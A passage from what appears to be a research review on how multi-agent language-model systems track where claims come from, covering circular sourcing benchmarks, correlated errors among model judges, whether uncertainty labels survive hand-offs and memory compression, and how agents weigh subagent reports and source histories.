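| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 74% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70% | 100% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B | 53% | 97% | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
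| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

In the main test, seven models treated the repeated claim as established in 29% to 96% of scenarios, while the other five did so in at most 5%. Among the six models with the highest rates, 79% of the answers that treated the claim as established explicitly cited agreement among several sources. But when an editor's note on one page said the figure was unverified and came from a single source, no model treated the claim as established in more than 4% of scenarios. The models could use a warning about the source much more reliably than they could recognize for themselves that the pages repeated a single source.

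Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus responded strongly when the links alone changed. Claude Haiku and Sonnet had done well in the main test, apparently by reacting to phrases such as an admission of guessing. When the origin's wording no longer contained such clues, they accepted most single-origin claims. In another version, the origins described their claims as personal guesses, and no model called the claim established in more than 4% of cases, even with two separate origins. That caution is reasonable, since two unsupported guesses are still weak evidence.

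Outside the main group, Gemini 3.1 Pro also used the links. It labeled the claim established in 18% of the sets with one origin and 99% of those with two.

The percentages depend heavily on the scenarios. The five commercial models with high rates averaged 67% on the main set, which Claude Opus wrote, but only 31% on a smaller set written by o3 and 39% on one written by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The commercial models stayed in the same two groups on all three sets, so the division between the groups is more reliable than any one model's rate.

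### Passing on the verdict

Some models could recognise a weak origin when asked directly, but did not use that knowledge in an ordinary answer. Jiao and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini increasingly direct help with 30 scenarios. Given a full map of the citations, it still described 22 of the claims as established. It described 6 that way when given a list of the pages where the citation paths ended, and none when given a label stating the type of source.

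They then had one agent read the pages and another write the answer. The answering agent saw only a short written briefing, sometimes with a typed record attached. The record had separate fields for the value, the type of source, whether anyone had verified the value independently, and the basis for that judgement. The table shows the results for the 100 weak-origin scenarios.

| Model | Recognised the weak origin | Established: own briefing only | Established: own briefing and own record | Established: Claude Opus's briefing and record |
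|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o labelled 97 of the scenarios correctly, but 76 answers written from its own briefings described the claim as established. When its labels were attached to the briefings, only 3 answers did so, all in the three scenarios it had labelled incorrectly. GPT-4o-mini improved less because most of its labels were wrong.

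Given correct records from Claude Opus, the four models accepted none of the 400 weak claims as established and all 384 well-supported ones. They followed the record even when the briefing beside it sounded confident. Putting the same information into a fixed English sentence instead of data fields gave identical results. When Opus was instead told to explain the claim's basis in a free-form briefing, the models still accepted no weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of the 384 well-supported ones. Opus had sometimes added other caveats, which made well-supported claims look doubtful.

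The answering models also followed incorrect records. When GPT-4.1-mini supplied the records, it wrongly labelled 41 weak scenarios as having independent sources. The four answering models called the claim established in 159 of the 164 cases with a wrong label and in none of the 236 with a correct one. The arrangement's accuracy therefore depends on the agent that assigns the labels.

Developers can test a labeller before using it, but the test needs to include well-supported claims as well as weak ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model, labelled all 100 weak scenarios correctly but recognised only 1 of the 96 good controls, because it called nearly everything weak. The cheaper GPT-5-mini labelled every case correctly. It also never described a weak claim as established when it answered directly from the pages, so for a single question it may be simpler to have it answer that way. A separate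 label is more useful when several agents will reuse the same finding.

### Invented claims, visible links and single claims

The scenarios use invented claims so that models can't answer from memory. On the real web, a model's training data may already show that a story is false, or the model may give a familiar publisher too much weight. Jiao and colleagues also collected twenty real cases of circular reporting or copying, including the false story that Alan MacMasters invented the electric toaster. Given only the repeated claims, GPT-4o-mini presented 12 of the 20 as established, and Claude Opus presented one. When the researchers added a page that explained the problem, GPT-4o-mini presented one and Opus presented none. Opus sometimes identified a story as false from its training, so its low count does not show that it traced the sources.

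Ten of these cases had another version that included the unsourced Wikipedia edit that started the claim. In seven of them, GPT-4o-mini still presented the claim as established, treating the edit as one more source that agreed.

LaunderBench also shows the model which page cites which. In practice, a program would have to infer missing links from publication dates, quotations, similar wording or, as Dong and colleagues did, shared errors. It might never find the origin. In a small pilot with 30 scenarios, neither GPT-4o-mini nor Claude Haiku called any claim established when every page kept the original caveat. When the search returned only confident copies without the origin, GPT-4o-mini called 23 claims established and Claude Haiku called 5.

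Each hand-off carried only one claim, whereas a real report may combine dozens with different sources. The record also had no label for a claim with one good source and many copies. The researchers have since added a field for the number of independent sources. In a separate counting test, models correctly identified a single independent record among copies in 25 to 30 of 30 cases. But when the right count was zero, GPT-4o-mini gave that answer in only 3 of 30 cases.

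### Does one model's approval support another's claim?

Agents can double-count evidence even when they don't cite the same page. Suppose the summariser claims that the additive slows capacity loss and a second model agrees. If neither has looked at measurements beyond the pilot study, it's unclear whether their agreement is further evidence for the claim.

Romanchuk and Bondar say that a second model's approval can't strengthen a claim by their strict standard. They define a claim's warrant as a pair ⟨O, I⟩, where O is the set of observations behind the claim and I is the set of rules for deriving it from them. A second model's approval adds to neither set. They reject the verdict of a "fact-checking tool" that is itself a language model for the same reason.

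Their theorem says that circular justification is unavoidable in a system that meets three assumptions:

- The system treats statements from agents and tools as interchangeable.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- Statements generated by language models can affect whether the system asserts a claim.

In the proof, an agent sends its claim to a tool that contains another language model. The system stores the tool's approval as an observation and uses it to upgrade the claim, even though language models generated both the claim and the approval.

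To prevent this, they would have software divide tools into three classes.

| Class | What the tool does | Example | Can its output count as an observation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | Reads the state of the outside world | A sensor or database query | Yes |
| Computation | Transforms observations by fixed rules | Sorting or filtering measurements | Yes |
| Generator | Produces new statements | A language model acting as an expert | No |

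Romanchuk and Bondar acknowledge that the theorem depends on its assumptions. A system that keeps generated statements out of its set of observations does not meet the second assumption, so the proof does not apply to it. They also use "circular" more broadly than usual. If one model approves another's claim, both statements are of the same type, but the claim is not being used to justify itself. The second model may have learned from different data and may catch errors that the first would miss.

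How much a checker's approval helps depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the first agent. Suppose the checker approves 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Its approval would normally triple the odds that a claim is true. But the checker sees only claims that the first agent has already accepted. If it approves 90% of the true claims in that group and 80% of the false ones, its approval multiplies the odds by only about 1.1.

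A checker that consults new evidence can add support even by the strict standard. If it finds a second battery trial, that trial is a new observation. The software should store the trial separately from the checker's verdict, since the checker could misread the trial.

The tool classes don't solve the problem of repeated sources. A web search is an observer because it reports what is on the web. In the Veramoor case, it correctly reports that five pages give the date 1204, but these are not five observations of when the town was founded.

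### How many votes is a panel worth?

Studies of language models as judges have measured how often models share mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families. The judges classified whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli counted a judgement as wrong if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. If k judges have an average correlation φ between their errors, their effective number of votes is

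k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right about 99.99% of the time. The panel's overall accuracy was 72.0%, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. Some of the answers counted as wrong may be defensible, because many of the items also divided human readers. Kohli's analysis found that differences in difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's results and those expected from independent judges.

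Two other studies used the same formula. *SynthAVE* (2026), a paper on labelling products for online shops, measured 21 combinations of models and prompts. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested judges that chose the better of two responses.

| Panel | Average correlation between errors | Effective votes |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli's 9 judges | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| 21 judges in the shopping study | 0.36 | 2.6 |
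| 10 judges built from 5 small open models | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 frontier models and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |

GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from different companies, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Using models from several companies therefore does not guarantee independent judgements. Mixing strong and weak models produced more effective votes, because the two groups tended to fail on different items.

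A panel with more effective votes doesn't necessarily make better decisions. On one dataset, the three frontier models had only 1.4 effective votes, but their majority was right 93.3% of the time. Five small open models had 2.8 effective votes and were right 70.5% of the time. The formula measures how much information the judges duplicate, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority vote. A panel with correlated errors can still outperform every one of its members, as the panel in *SynthAVE* did.

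The main danger is treating each vote as separate evidence. If ten judges each compare the same 100 pairs of responses, they produce 1,000 votes but have examined only 100 pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that a statistical test that counted every vote separately declared one system significantly better in up to 28% of cases where a test based on pairs did not.

### Giving the judges evidence

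If models share mistakes because they rely on similar training, giving them a source should reduce those mistakes. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) tested this with three small open models. The models judged true claims and altered versions with a wrong number or name, first from memory and then with a trusted reference.

Without references, all three models accepted 15.9% of the claims with wrong numbers and 3.1% of those with wrong names. These rates were about 3 and 18 times what independent errors would have produced. With references, the three models never all accepted the same false claim. On scientific claims, unanimous mistakes fell from 10 of 190 to none, although the models' remaining errors were still correlated.

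This is a best case, because the researchers supplied references known to be relevant. In a harder test on scientific claims, a simple keyword search had to find the evidence. Checking every claim that the majority had accepted reduced the share of false claims accepted from 21.1% to 1.6%. But the share of true claims accepted also fell, from 59.5% to 29.5%, because the search often failed to find support for them.

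References can also distract judges from other errors. When false claims contradicted themselves, a majority of the judges accepted 1.3% of them without references and 13.8% with references. Zhou and Lin conclude that references help with errors that the evidence can resolve, but not necessarily with errors in a claim's own logic.

Many systems seek more evidence only when their judges disagree. These systems would miss every case where all the judges accept the same false claim. Zhou and Lin instead measure how often a panel's judges make the same mistakes on claims with known answers. If the rate is too high, the system checks every claim that the majority accepts. This measurement can go out of date when the type of claim changes, so they recommend repeating it.

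### Agents that have read one another's answers

Discussion can create agreement among agents. *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* (2025) proposes a system that stops the discussion when more than two thirds of the agents agree with high confidence. If one agent has persuaded the others of a mistake, they could meet that condition without any new evidence.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, found that the share of agents who agree on an answer can understate or overstate how likely it is to be correct. Suppose two of five agents answer 12 and the other three give three different answers. Only 40% agree on 12, but it may be more credible than that share suggests because the other answers are scattered. If the five agents instead work in a line, each reading the previous answer, they can all repeat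 one error. In the tests, independent agents were more accurate on school maths than their level of agreement implied, while agents in a line were less accurate than their agreement implied on questions about common misconceptions.

The CAGE-CAL method compares how agents answer a question when they communicate and when each works alone. It represents each situation as a graph that records which agents could read one another's answers and which tend to be right or wrong together on similar questions. The graph also groups agents that share a model family, a role or an answer. A program trained on questions with known answers uses both graphs and the difference between them to estimate the probability that the group's answer is right.

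| Method | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents who agree | 0.728 | 0.180 |
| DiscoUQ-LLM, the strongest earlier trained method | 0.735 | 0.071 |
| CAGE-CAL | 0.836 | 0.056 |

These are averages over five benchmarks and five ways of arranging the agents. CAGE-CAL also worked on arrangements absent from its training, with an AUROC of 0.822. The comparison with agents working alone contributed little to the ranking. A version that used only the graph of communicating agents reached 0.813, and adding the other graph raised this to 0.819. Most of the improvement over earlier methods came from modelling how the agents were related.

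The comparison also requires an extra run in which the agents don't communicate. A chain could get much of the same information by having each agent write down its answer and sources before reading anyone else's. An orchestrator could then see whether three agents had reached a conclusion separately or whether two had changed their answers after reading the third's. It would still have to compare their sources, because three agents that never communicated may all have read the same pilot study.

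Kostka and Chudziak (2026), in *Controlling Uncertainty and Hallucination Risk in Multi-Agent Fact Verification*, instead set a limit on the average share of accepted claims that may be false. Their method lowers a claim's score when the agents disagree about the facts, then uses calibration data to choose the minimum score for accepting a claim. With a limit of 2%, it accepted 71.7% of the claims it should have accepted, compared with 47.4% for simpler methods.

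The penalty for disagreement can't catch an error that all the agents share. Only the calibration step can protect against such errors, by setting a stricter threshold if the agents were often unanimous and wrong on the calibration claims. The 2% limit may no longer hold if the agents share a mistake about a subject that those claims didn't cover.

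## Do written labels survive, and do later agents act on them?

A record of where a claim came from and how uncertain it is is useful only if it reaches later agents and affects what they do. But an agent can copy the label "unverified" exactly and still treat the claim as certain.

### Five agents, with and without a record

Cao and Dou tested whether labels survive in their chain of five summarising agents. They used claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER that the available Wikipedia evidence neither supports nor contradicts. In the text-only version, agents passed on only their summaries. In the other version, they also received a record of each claim's support status, source, evidence and transmission history, and had to return these fields with their own wording of the claim. No agent received new evidence.

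The experiment used five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the same-model chains, one model did all five steps. In the mixed chain, Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Granite always worked in that order. Each claim went through every chain three times.

A natural language inference model tested whether each output entailed the original claim and whether the claim entailed the output. The two counted as equivalent if both were true, and the output counted as "expanded" if only the first was. By this rule, "The additive slows capacity loss" is an expansion of "The additive may slow capacity loss". A separate measure gave the share of details that neither the original claim nor the evidence supported.

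| After five agents | Same model, text only | Same model, record | Mixed, text only | Mixed, record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent to the original | 62.67% | 96.95% | 31.33% | 95.73% |
| Expanded | 14.67% | 0.49% | 28.93% | 0.67% |
| Contradicts the original | 11.37% | 1.57% | 20.67% | 2.07% |
| Shortened or lost | 11.30% | 0.99% | 19.06% | 1.53% |
| Unsupported details | 31.1% | 2.1% | 59.0% | 2.9% |

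More than half of the loss in the mixed text-only chain happened at the fourth step, where the share of equivalent claims fell from 79.27% after Llama to 41.60% after Mistral. In the same-model chains, the share fell by less than two points on average at that step, which suggests that the large drop was due to Mistral rather than its position in the chain. But the models always ran in the same order, so the experiment can't confirm this.

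### Format or information?

The record gave agents more information and also changed the form of their output. All the agents had instructions to write a "concise verified summary", but those with a record had to put the claim in its own field, where they could copy it. The mixed chain suggests that they did, since every output from the first three agents was equivalent to the original and the average distance in meaning rounded to 0.000. A record with only a field for the claim, and no source or support status, might have had much the same effect. Cao and Dou did not test this, but they call for tests of the record's separate parts.

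The text-only chain also doesn't show how well hedges survive in writing, because its agents never learned that the claims were unverified and so had no uncertainty to pass on.

To measure whether the records survived, Cao and Dou checked that each output was valid JSON (a standard data format) and that its support status, source, evidence and history were correct. In the mixed chain, the share of outputs passing every check was 100% for Qwen and Gemma, 99.67% for Llama, 64.60% for Mistral and 99.93% for Granite. The checks compared each output with the metadata supplied at that stage, so the final 99.93% measures how well Granite copied its own input and doesn't mean that it recovered what Mistral had lost.

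A record is unbroken only if it passes at every stage. In the mixed chain, between 64.2% and 64.6% of records were unbroken, depending on how many failed at more than one stage. The same reasoning gives a range of 52% to 84% for the same-model chains, whose final stage scored 91.45%. Some of the failures may be minor, since a formatting error counts as much as a missing source.

Larger models would probably lose fewer fields, since copying was a problem mainly for small models in the test of quotations from clinical guidelines. But larger models might also distort plain text less, so a record might not help them as much.

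### The same doubt as a field or an aside

Kwon kept the information the same and changed only its form. For the battery claim, Kwon's four-field record could look like this:

```
CLAIM: The additive slows capacity loss
SOURCE: pilot study of 24 cells
CERTAINTY: hedged
AS_OF: March 2026
```

The main experiment used a shorter version with labels for only the source and certainty. Kwon wrote 60 claims on subjects such as medicine, news and scheduling, and gave each a source and a reason for doubt. One form of each claim put these in labelled fields, and the other put the same words in brackets, as in "The additive slows capacity loss (per pilot study of 24 cells; not yet repeated)".

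A model then had to compress this note and some unrelated ones, such as "Standup moved to 9:45am on Tuesdays", into a memory of at most 25 words, or 12 in a harder version. The unrelated notes were the same for both forms of a claim. A separate call to the model received only the memory and the claim, and judged whether the memory presented the claim as fact, presented it with some doubt, or left it out.

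Claude Haiku 4.5 kept the doubt in 30.3% of cases with fields and 14.4% with brackets. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept it in 56.1% of cases with fields and 40.8% with brackets. The difference was 15 to 16 points on both models. On Haiku, fields did better for 37 claims, brackets did better for two, and the rest tied.

| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Labelled fields | Brackets |
|---|---|---|
| Stored with its doubt | 30.3% | 14.4% |
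| Stored as plain fact | 14.4% | 22.2% |
| Left out | 55.3% | 63.3% |

Leaving out a claim is often less harmful than storing it as fact. Among the claims it stored, Haiku preserved the doubt in 68% when it was written in fields, compared with 39% when it was written in brackets. With Sonnet, fields reduced the share of claims stored as plain fact from about a quarter to under a tenth.

Kwon then wrote 60 new claims and published a prediction before running them on Haiku. Labelled fields again did better, 28.6% to 13.1%. An earlier version with ten claims about office work had found a difference of only 3.7 points, small enough to be chance. The effect was small when the model had more room, so labelled fields help mainly when a memory system has to cut a lot.

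The judge was usually the same model that had written the memory. Kwon checked 50 memories by hand and agreed with the judge on 86%, but Kwon had designed the experiment and was the only person to label the sample. Fields also did better on both models when a program using word lists replaced the judge.

### Labels help, but extra length does not

Labelled fields differ from brackets in several ways, so Kwon tested four more formats. Adding labels to text already on separate lines raised the share of doubts kept by 9.7 points on Haiku and 12.8 on Sonnet. Adding an uninformative sentence to the bracketed version made it longer than the labelled record but didn't help either model. The padding made Sonnet 10.3 points worse by the model judge's count but 5.8 points better by the word lists, so it's unclear whether padding does harm.

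Kwon also tested full sentences, such as "The additive slows capacity loss. This came from a pilot study of 24 cells. It is not yet repeated." Neither model showed a clear difference between this format and labelled fields. But the two models responded to different features. Writing the doubt as a full sentence rather than a short phrase gained 12.5 points on Haiku and almost nothing on Sonnet. A developer choosing between formats should therefore test them on the model that will do the compressing.

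A lost hedge that is restored as an aside may not survive the next compression. In a pilot with ten notes, Kwon had a model put back missing doubts before compression. It changed eight notes and used 23.4% more input, but none of the final results improved. The model had put the doubts in brackets, and the next compression removed them.

Labelled fields worked worst when sources disagreed. For the claim "The Helsinki office owns the relationship", the sales team said Helsinki, but the account plan listed Berlin. The source field had to hold both statements, which in effect turned it back into an aside. For the seven claims of this kind, fields had an advantage of 12 points on Haiku and close to zero on Sonnet. A format with a separate entry for each source might help, but Kwon has not tested one.

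A wrong label is harder to catch than a missing one. A program can easily check whether the certainty field is empty. To catch a rumour labelled "asserted", it has to detect the doubt in the original text, which word lists often miss.

### Confident wording mattered more than the named source

In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon studied what agents do with the labels that survive. In one test, an agent could approve expense requests, deny them, or escalate them to someone else. It relied on a remembered figure for the remaining budget, and that figure was too high. Kwon changed only how the memory presented the figure. The table shows the share of all requests that the agent wrongly approved.

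| How the memory presented the budget | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen-2.5-72B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a plain figure | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| "A user states" | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| From the "system of record" | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| "Probably around" | 33% | 5% | 38% | 38% | 30% |
| "Rumor has it" | 15% | 3% | 38% | 10% | 23% |
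| "A user thinks" | 15% | 33% | 38% | 15% | 38% |
| Recorded but never reconciled | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Requests over the true budget made up 38% of the total, so the top three rows show that the agents approved every one of them. The source given for the figure made no difference, whether it was a user, an official system or unstated. Expressions of doubt had more effect, but GPT-4o mini ignored all of them except the statement that nobody had reconciled the figure.

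The source might matter more if the agent could compare two figures. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that all models preferred information with a named source when they had to choose between conflicting pieces of information. Kwon's agents had only one figure and could either use it or escalate. In a similar test with access rights, Haiku became more cautious when the memory attributed the claim to a user, but the other models barely changed.

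The access test also compared kinds of hedges in a memory that wrongly described an employee, Alice, as an administrator. The agent had to decide which resources she could open. With "probably", "may" or "might", the five models wrongly granted between 0% and 13% of requests on average. With hearsay such as "someone said" or "reportedly", they wrongly granted 27% to 54%. With "reportedly" alone, the rate was 81% on four of the models, the same as with a plain assertion.

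Kwon read the agents' explanations for some of the "reportedly" cases. Claude Sonnet's explanations mentioned the uncertainty for 18 of the 19 requests it granted. Those from GPT-4o mini and Llama never addressed it, and changed "reportedly an admin" to "an admin". A hedge can therefore fail because the agent overlooks it or treats the remaining evidence as sufficient. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests based on hearsay.

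### Warnings that apply to everything

Developers could leave a memory's wording alone and add a warning. Kwon compared a passive tag with an instruction. The tag was a bracketed note that the ledger entries behind a figure were gone and that nobody had reconciled the figure. The instruction told the agent that the figure was unreliable and that it should escalate any decision that depended on the figure.

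To find out the downsides of these warnings, Kwon also attached similar ones to correct memories in the access task, where the right response was to make a decision.

| Model | Wrong budget decisions, no warning | Wrong budget decisions, tag | Wrong budget decisions, instruction | Correct access memories escalated, tag | Correct access memories escalated, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 6% | 0% | 42% | 100% |
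| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% | 19% | 0% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66% | 34% | 6% | 19% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66% | 66% | 0% | 14% | 100% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 66% | 63% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The tag worked well on the Claude models, partly on Llama, and hardly at all on GPT-4o mini and Qwen. But in the earlier budget test, GPT-4o mini and Qwen both stopped making wrong approvals when the memory included a note that nobody had reconciled the figure. Small differences in wording or set-up may therefore determine whether a model acts on a warning.

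The instruction prevented nearly all the wrong decisions by making the agents escalate, but it also made them escalate whenever the memory was correct. The agents were following their instructions and had no way to be selective, because the same warning appeared on good and bad memories and they had nothing else to check.

A label can help an agent tell strong claims from weak ones only if the two kinds of claim are labelled differently. The typed records in LaunderBench made this distinction, and Jiao and colleagues also told the answering agent to state how well established its answer was, "taking the provenance record into account". The distinction and the instruction may both help explain why those agents followed the records so closely.

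### Old memories and a second source

A memory that is accurate when an agent stores it can also become wrong later. Kwon wrote conversations in which someone mentioned that Alice was an administrator, then moved on to other subjects. Alice's access was later reduced to "viewer". Two memory systems, mem0 and LangMem, processed the conversations, and an agent used each system's output to decide 16 requests.

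When the conversation mentioned the change, mem0 and LangMem both updated the memory, and the agent wrongly granted no requests. When the change happened elsewhere, both systems kept the promotion as current, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

A memory system cannot store a correction it never receives. Better labelling could at least show how old the information is, but mem0's memory already roughly dated the promotion, to "around June 19, 2026", and the agent still relied on the memory. A separate date field might make the age more noticeable, but Kwon did not test whether agents would then check old memories.

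Giving the agent a second source worked much better. Kwon added a staff directory that correctly listed Alice as a viewer and told the agent to check the memory against it. Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o mini and Llama then decided all 30 requests correctly without escalating any. When the directory agreed with the memory, they granted the legitimate requests. They also followed the directory when the memory was a plain assertion with no warning attached, so the improvement came from the second source.

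This was an easy version of the problem, because the prompt called the directory authoritative and its entries were always right. With two sources of unknown quality, the agent would have to decide which to believe.

### Recognising the better source without using it

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested that decision in 13 models. In each scenario, two sources gave conflicting reports about something with two possible states, such as where an object was. One source had been right in 7 of its last 8 reports and the other in 4 of 8. They asked the model which source had the better record and, in a separate request, which state it thought was correct. They then swapped the two records and measured how much the model's choices changed.

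| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choices after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

A change of 100 points means the model always chose the answer from the source with the better record. If past accuracy is a good guide, that is the best policy. A source that is right half the time on a question with two answers provides no information, so the other source's answer has a 7 in 8 chance of being right. Qwen3.8-27B could almost always identify the better source, but its choices didn't depend on which source was better.

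Zhang and colleagues then tried to make three Qwen models use the information they had. They restated the relevant facts in prose, arranged them in a ledger, or combined the ledger with a general rule for weighing evidence. A control added irrelevant material of similar length. The figures below are again the change in choices after the swap, in percentage points.

| What the model received | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
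|---|---|---|
| The original scenario | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Scenario and irrelevant material | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Scenario and facts restated in prose | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| Scenario and the same facts in a ledger | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| Scenario, ledger and rule | 64.4 | 65.0 |

Restating the facts in prose helped, and the ledger added little more. The rule had the largest effect. Kwon found that labelled fields help a doubt survive compression, but here the model already had all the facts in front of it and needed to be told what to do with them.

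Even the rule didn't work for the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, where the change never exceeded 0.6 points. The scenarios are artificial, and the researchers did not try the rule on GPT-5.4 or any other model outside the Qwen family.

The scenarios also stated each source's record, whereas agents often have to work out for themselves which source to trust. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a large test in which models were close to chance at telling reliable sources from unreliable ones, and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability. Models can also struggle to identify the source of a stored claim. In *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 76.5% of questions about sources correctly with the full history available, and Qwen3-32B answered 41.2%. Questions about the current value of a fact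 were easier.

### Reports from subagents

An orchestrator often has to judge a subagent's report without seeing the documents behind it. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to summarise three documents using a subagent's five-sentence summary of each. When the researchers replaced a main claim in a summary with a false one, the models repeated the false claim 40.1% of the time on average. Even when a model had given the right information without help, it adopted the false claim 26.8% of the time.

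Similar errors occurred with web search and a code interpreter. Some models questioned a wrong result in their reasoning, and even stated the correct answer, but still gave the user the wrong one without a warning. If an agent expresses doubt only in its reasoning, the next agent doesn't receive it.

Yang and colleagues also found that labeling search results as low-reliability made every tested model less likely to adopt false content, but only partly solved the problem. Instructions to verify the results worked better, reducing errors for all three tools and largely preserving accuracy when the results were correct. Kwon's instruction to distrust a memory did not preserve accuracy when the memory was correct, but those agents had nothing to verify the memory against.

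A subagent can make verification easier by including its evidence, which was the part of its message that mattered most in the GAIA2 experiment in *Proactive Agentic Orchestration*. In one published example, a subagent had to find Greenland's 2020 population as given on Wikipedia at the start of 2021. After 26 searches and page visits, it sent the orchestrator its status (the figure was still missing), a request (access to old versions of the page) and its evidence (its searches had returned only more recent numbers). The orchestrator gave it a tool for running code and instructions for retrieving the old page, where the subagent found the figure, 56,081.

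Without the evidence, the orchestrator could have determined that the subagent was stuck, but not whether more searching might help. The extra messages accounted for about 9% of the total cost of each task on GAIA2 and an estimated 35% on GAIA, an older benchmark. The total cost was still lower than that of two similar systems on both benchmarks, because the orchestrator and subagents did less other work.

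Handoff reports don't need a fixed structure to be useful. *Handoff Debt* (2026) studied coding agents that took over unfinished tasks and found that ordinary summaries were competitive with structured notes in several conditions. The structured notes were easier to inspect because they had set places for evidence, remaining doubts and points to verify. Either kind could mislead a new agent that trusted its predecessor's interpretation too much.

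### Learning which agents to trust

If a record names the agent that made a claim, later agents can consider that agent's past performance. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Context Learning*, first tested whether models do this without special help. They gave small models five earlier questions with answers from two other agents, one always right and one always wrong, then a new question with both agents' answers. They trained the models by rewarding correct final answers.

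The test reversed the roles, so that the agent with the good history was now wrong. A model that relied on the history should have done much worse. But Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy on a set of maths problems fell only from 86.5% to 81.1% when it could read the agents' reasoning. It had apparently learned to judge the new answers and largely ignore the history. When both agents were wrong, its accuracy fell to 48.7%, so it still depended heavily on what they said.

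Zhou and colleagues' solution splits the task into two stages. The model first sees only the history and writes a profile of each agent's reliability, so the new answers can't influence the profiles. It then sees the profiles, the new question and the new answers, but not the history. One version also rewards the model during training for correctly naming the most reliable agent.

Larger models could use this method without extra training. In the main tests, they received answers from four other agents. In the ordinary setting, one was a strong model and the other three were weak. In the deceptive setting, one agent always gave the right answer and three gave plausible wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, when models saw the other agents' answers but not their reasoning.

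| Model | Ordinary, no history → profiles | Deceptive, no history → profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-30B | 73.3% → 77.8% | 75.6% → 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.1% → 84.4% | 83.3% → 87.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85.6% → 86.7% | 85.6% → 88.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 82.2% → 85.6% | 84.4% → 97.8% |

Each question is worth 1.1 points, so the gains in the ordinary setting amount to one to four questions. The gains were also inconsistent. On a science test with only 40 questions, profiles lowered Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy in the ordinary setting from 92.5% to 85.0%. The strong agent in that test was also Gemini 3 Flash, so its answers added little new information. The larger gains in the deceptive setting depend on an agent that is always right, since a model could answer every question correctly by finding that agent and copying it.

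The history contained the agents' earlier answers but did not mark which were correct. The method therefore needs a model that can judge those answers, or at least recognise patterns in them. A developer could instead supply the results of past checks.

Trust based on past performance can also spread errors. When Zhou and colleagues made the previously reliable agent give wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy fell by more than 40% with the profiles. This shows that it was using the history and would follow a trusted agent even when that agent was wrong. The researchers warn that a reliable agent may later fail or become compromised. For example, a reading agent that has handled ordinary papers well for months might start to misread scanned tables, and its good record would make those errors more likely to be accepted.

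## Can software carry the record so that no model can drop it?

More than a third of the records in Cao and Dou's mixed chain broke because each model had to write the record out again for the next. Ordinary code copies a field exactly every time, so one remedy is to let code move the record and let models handle only the text. According to Xia and colleagues, no later human review can restore a signal of uncertainty that an interface between two programs has dropped, which is a reason to do this at the hand-off itself. Databases have worked this way for two decades, but they have one advantage that agents lack.

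### Algebra for exact queries

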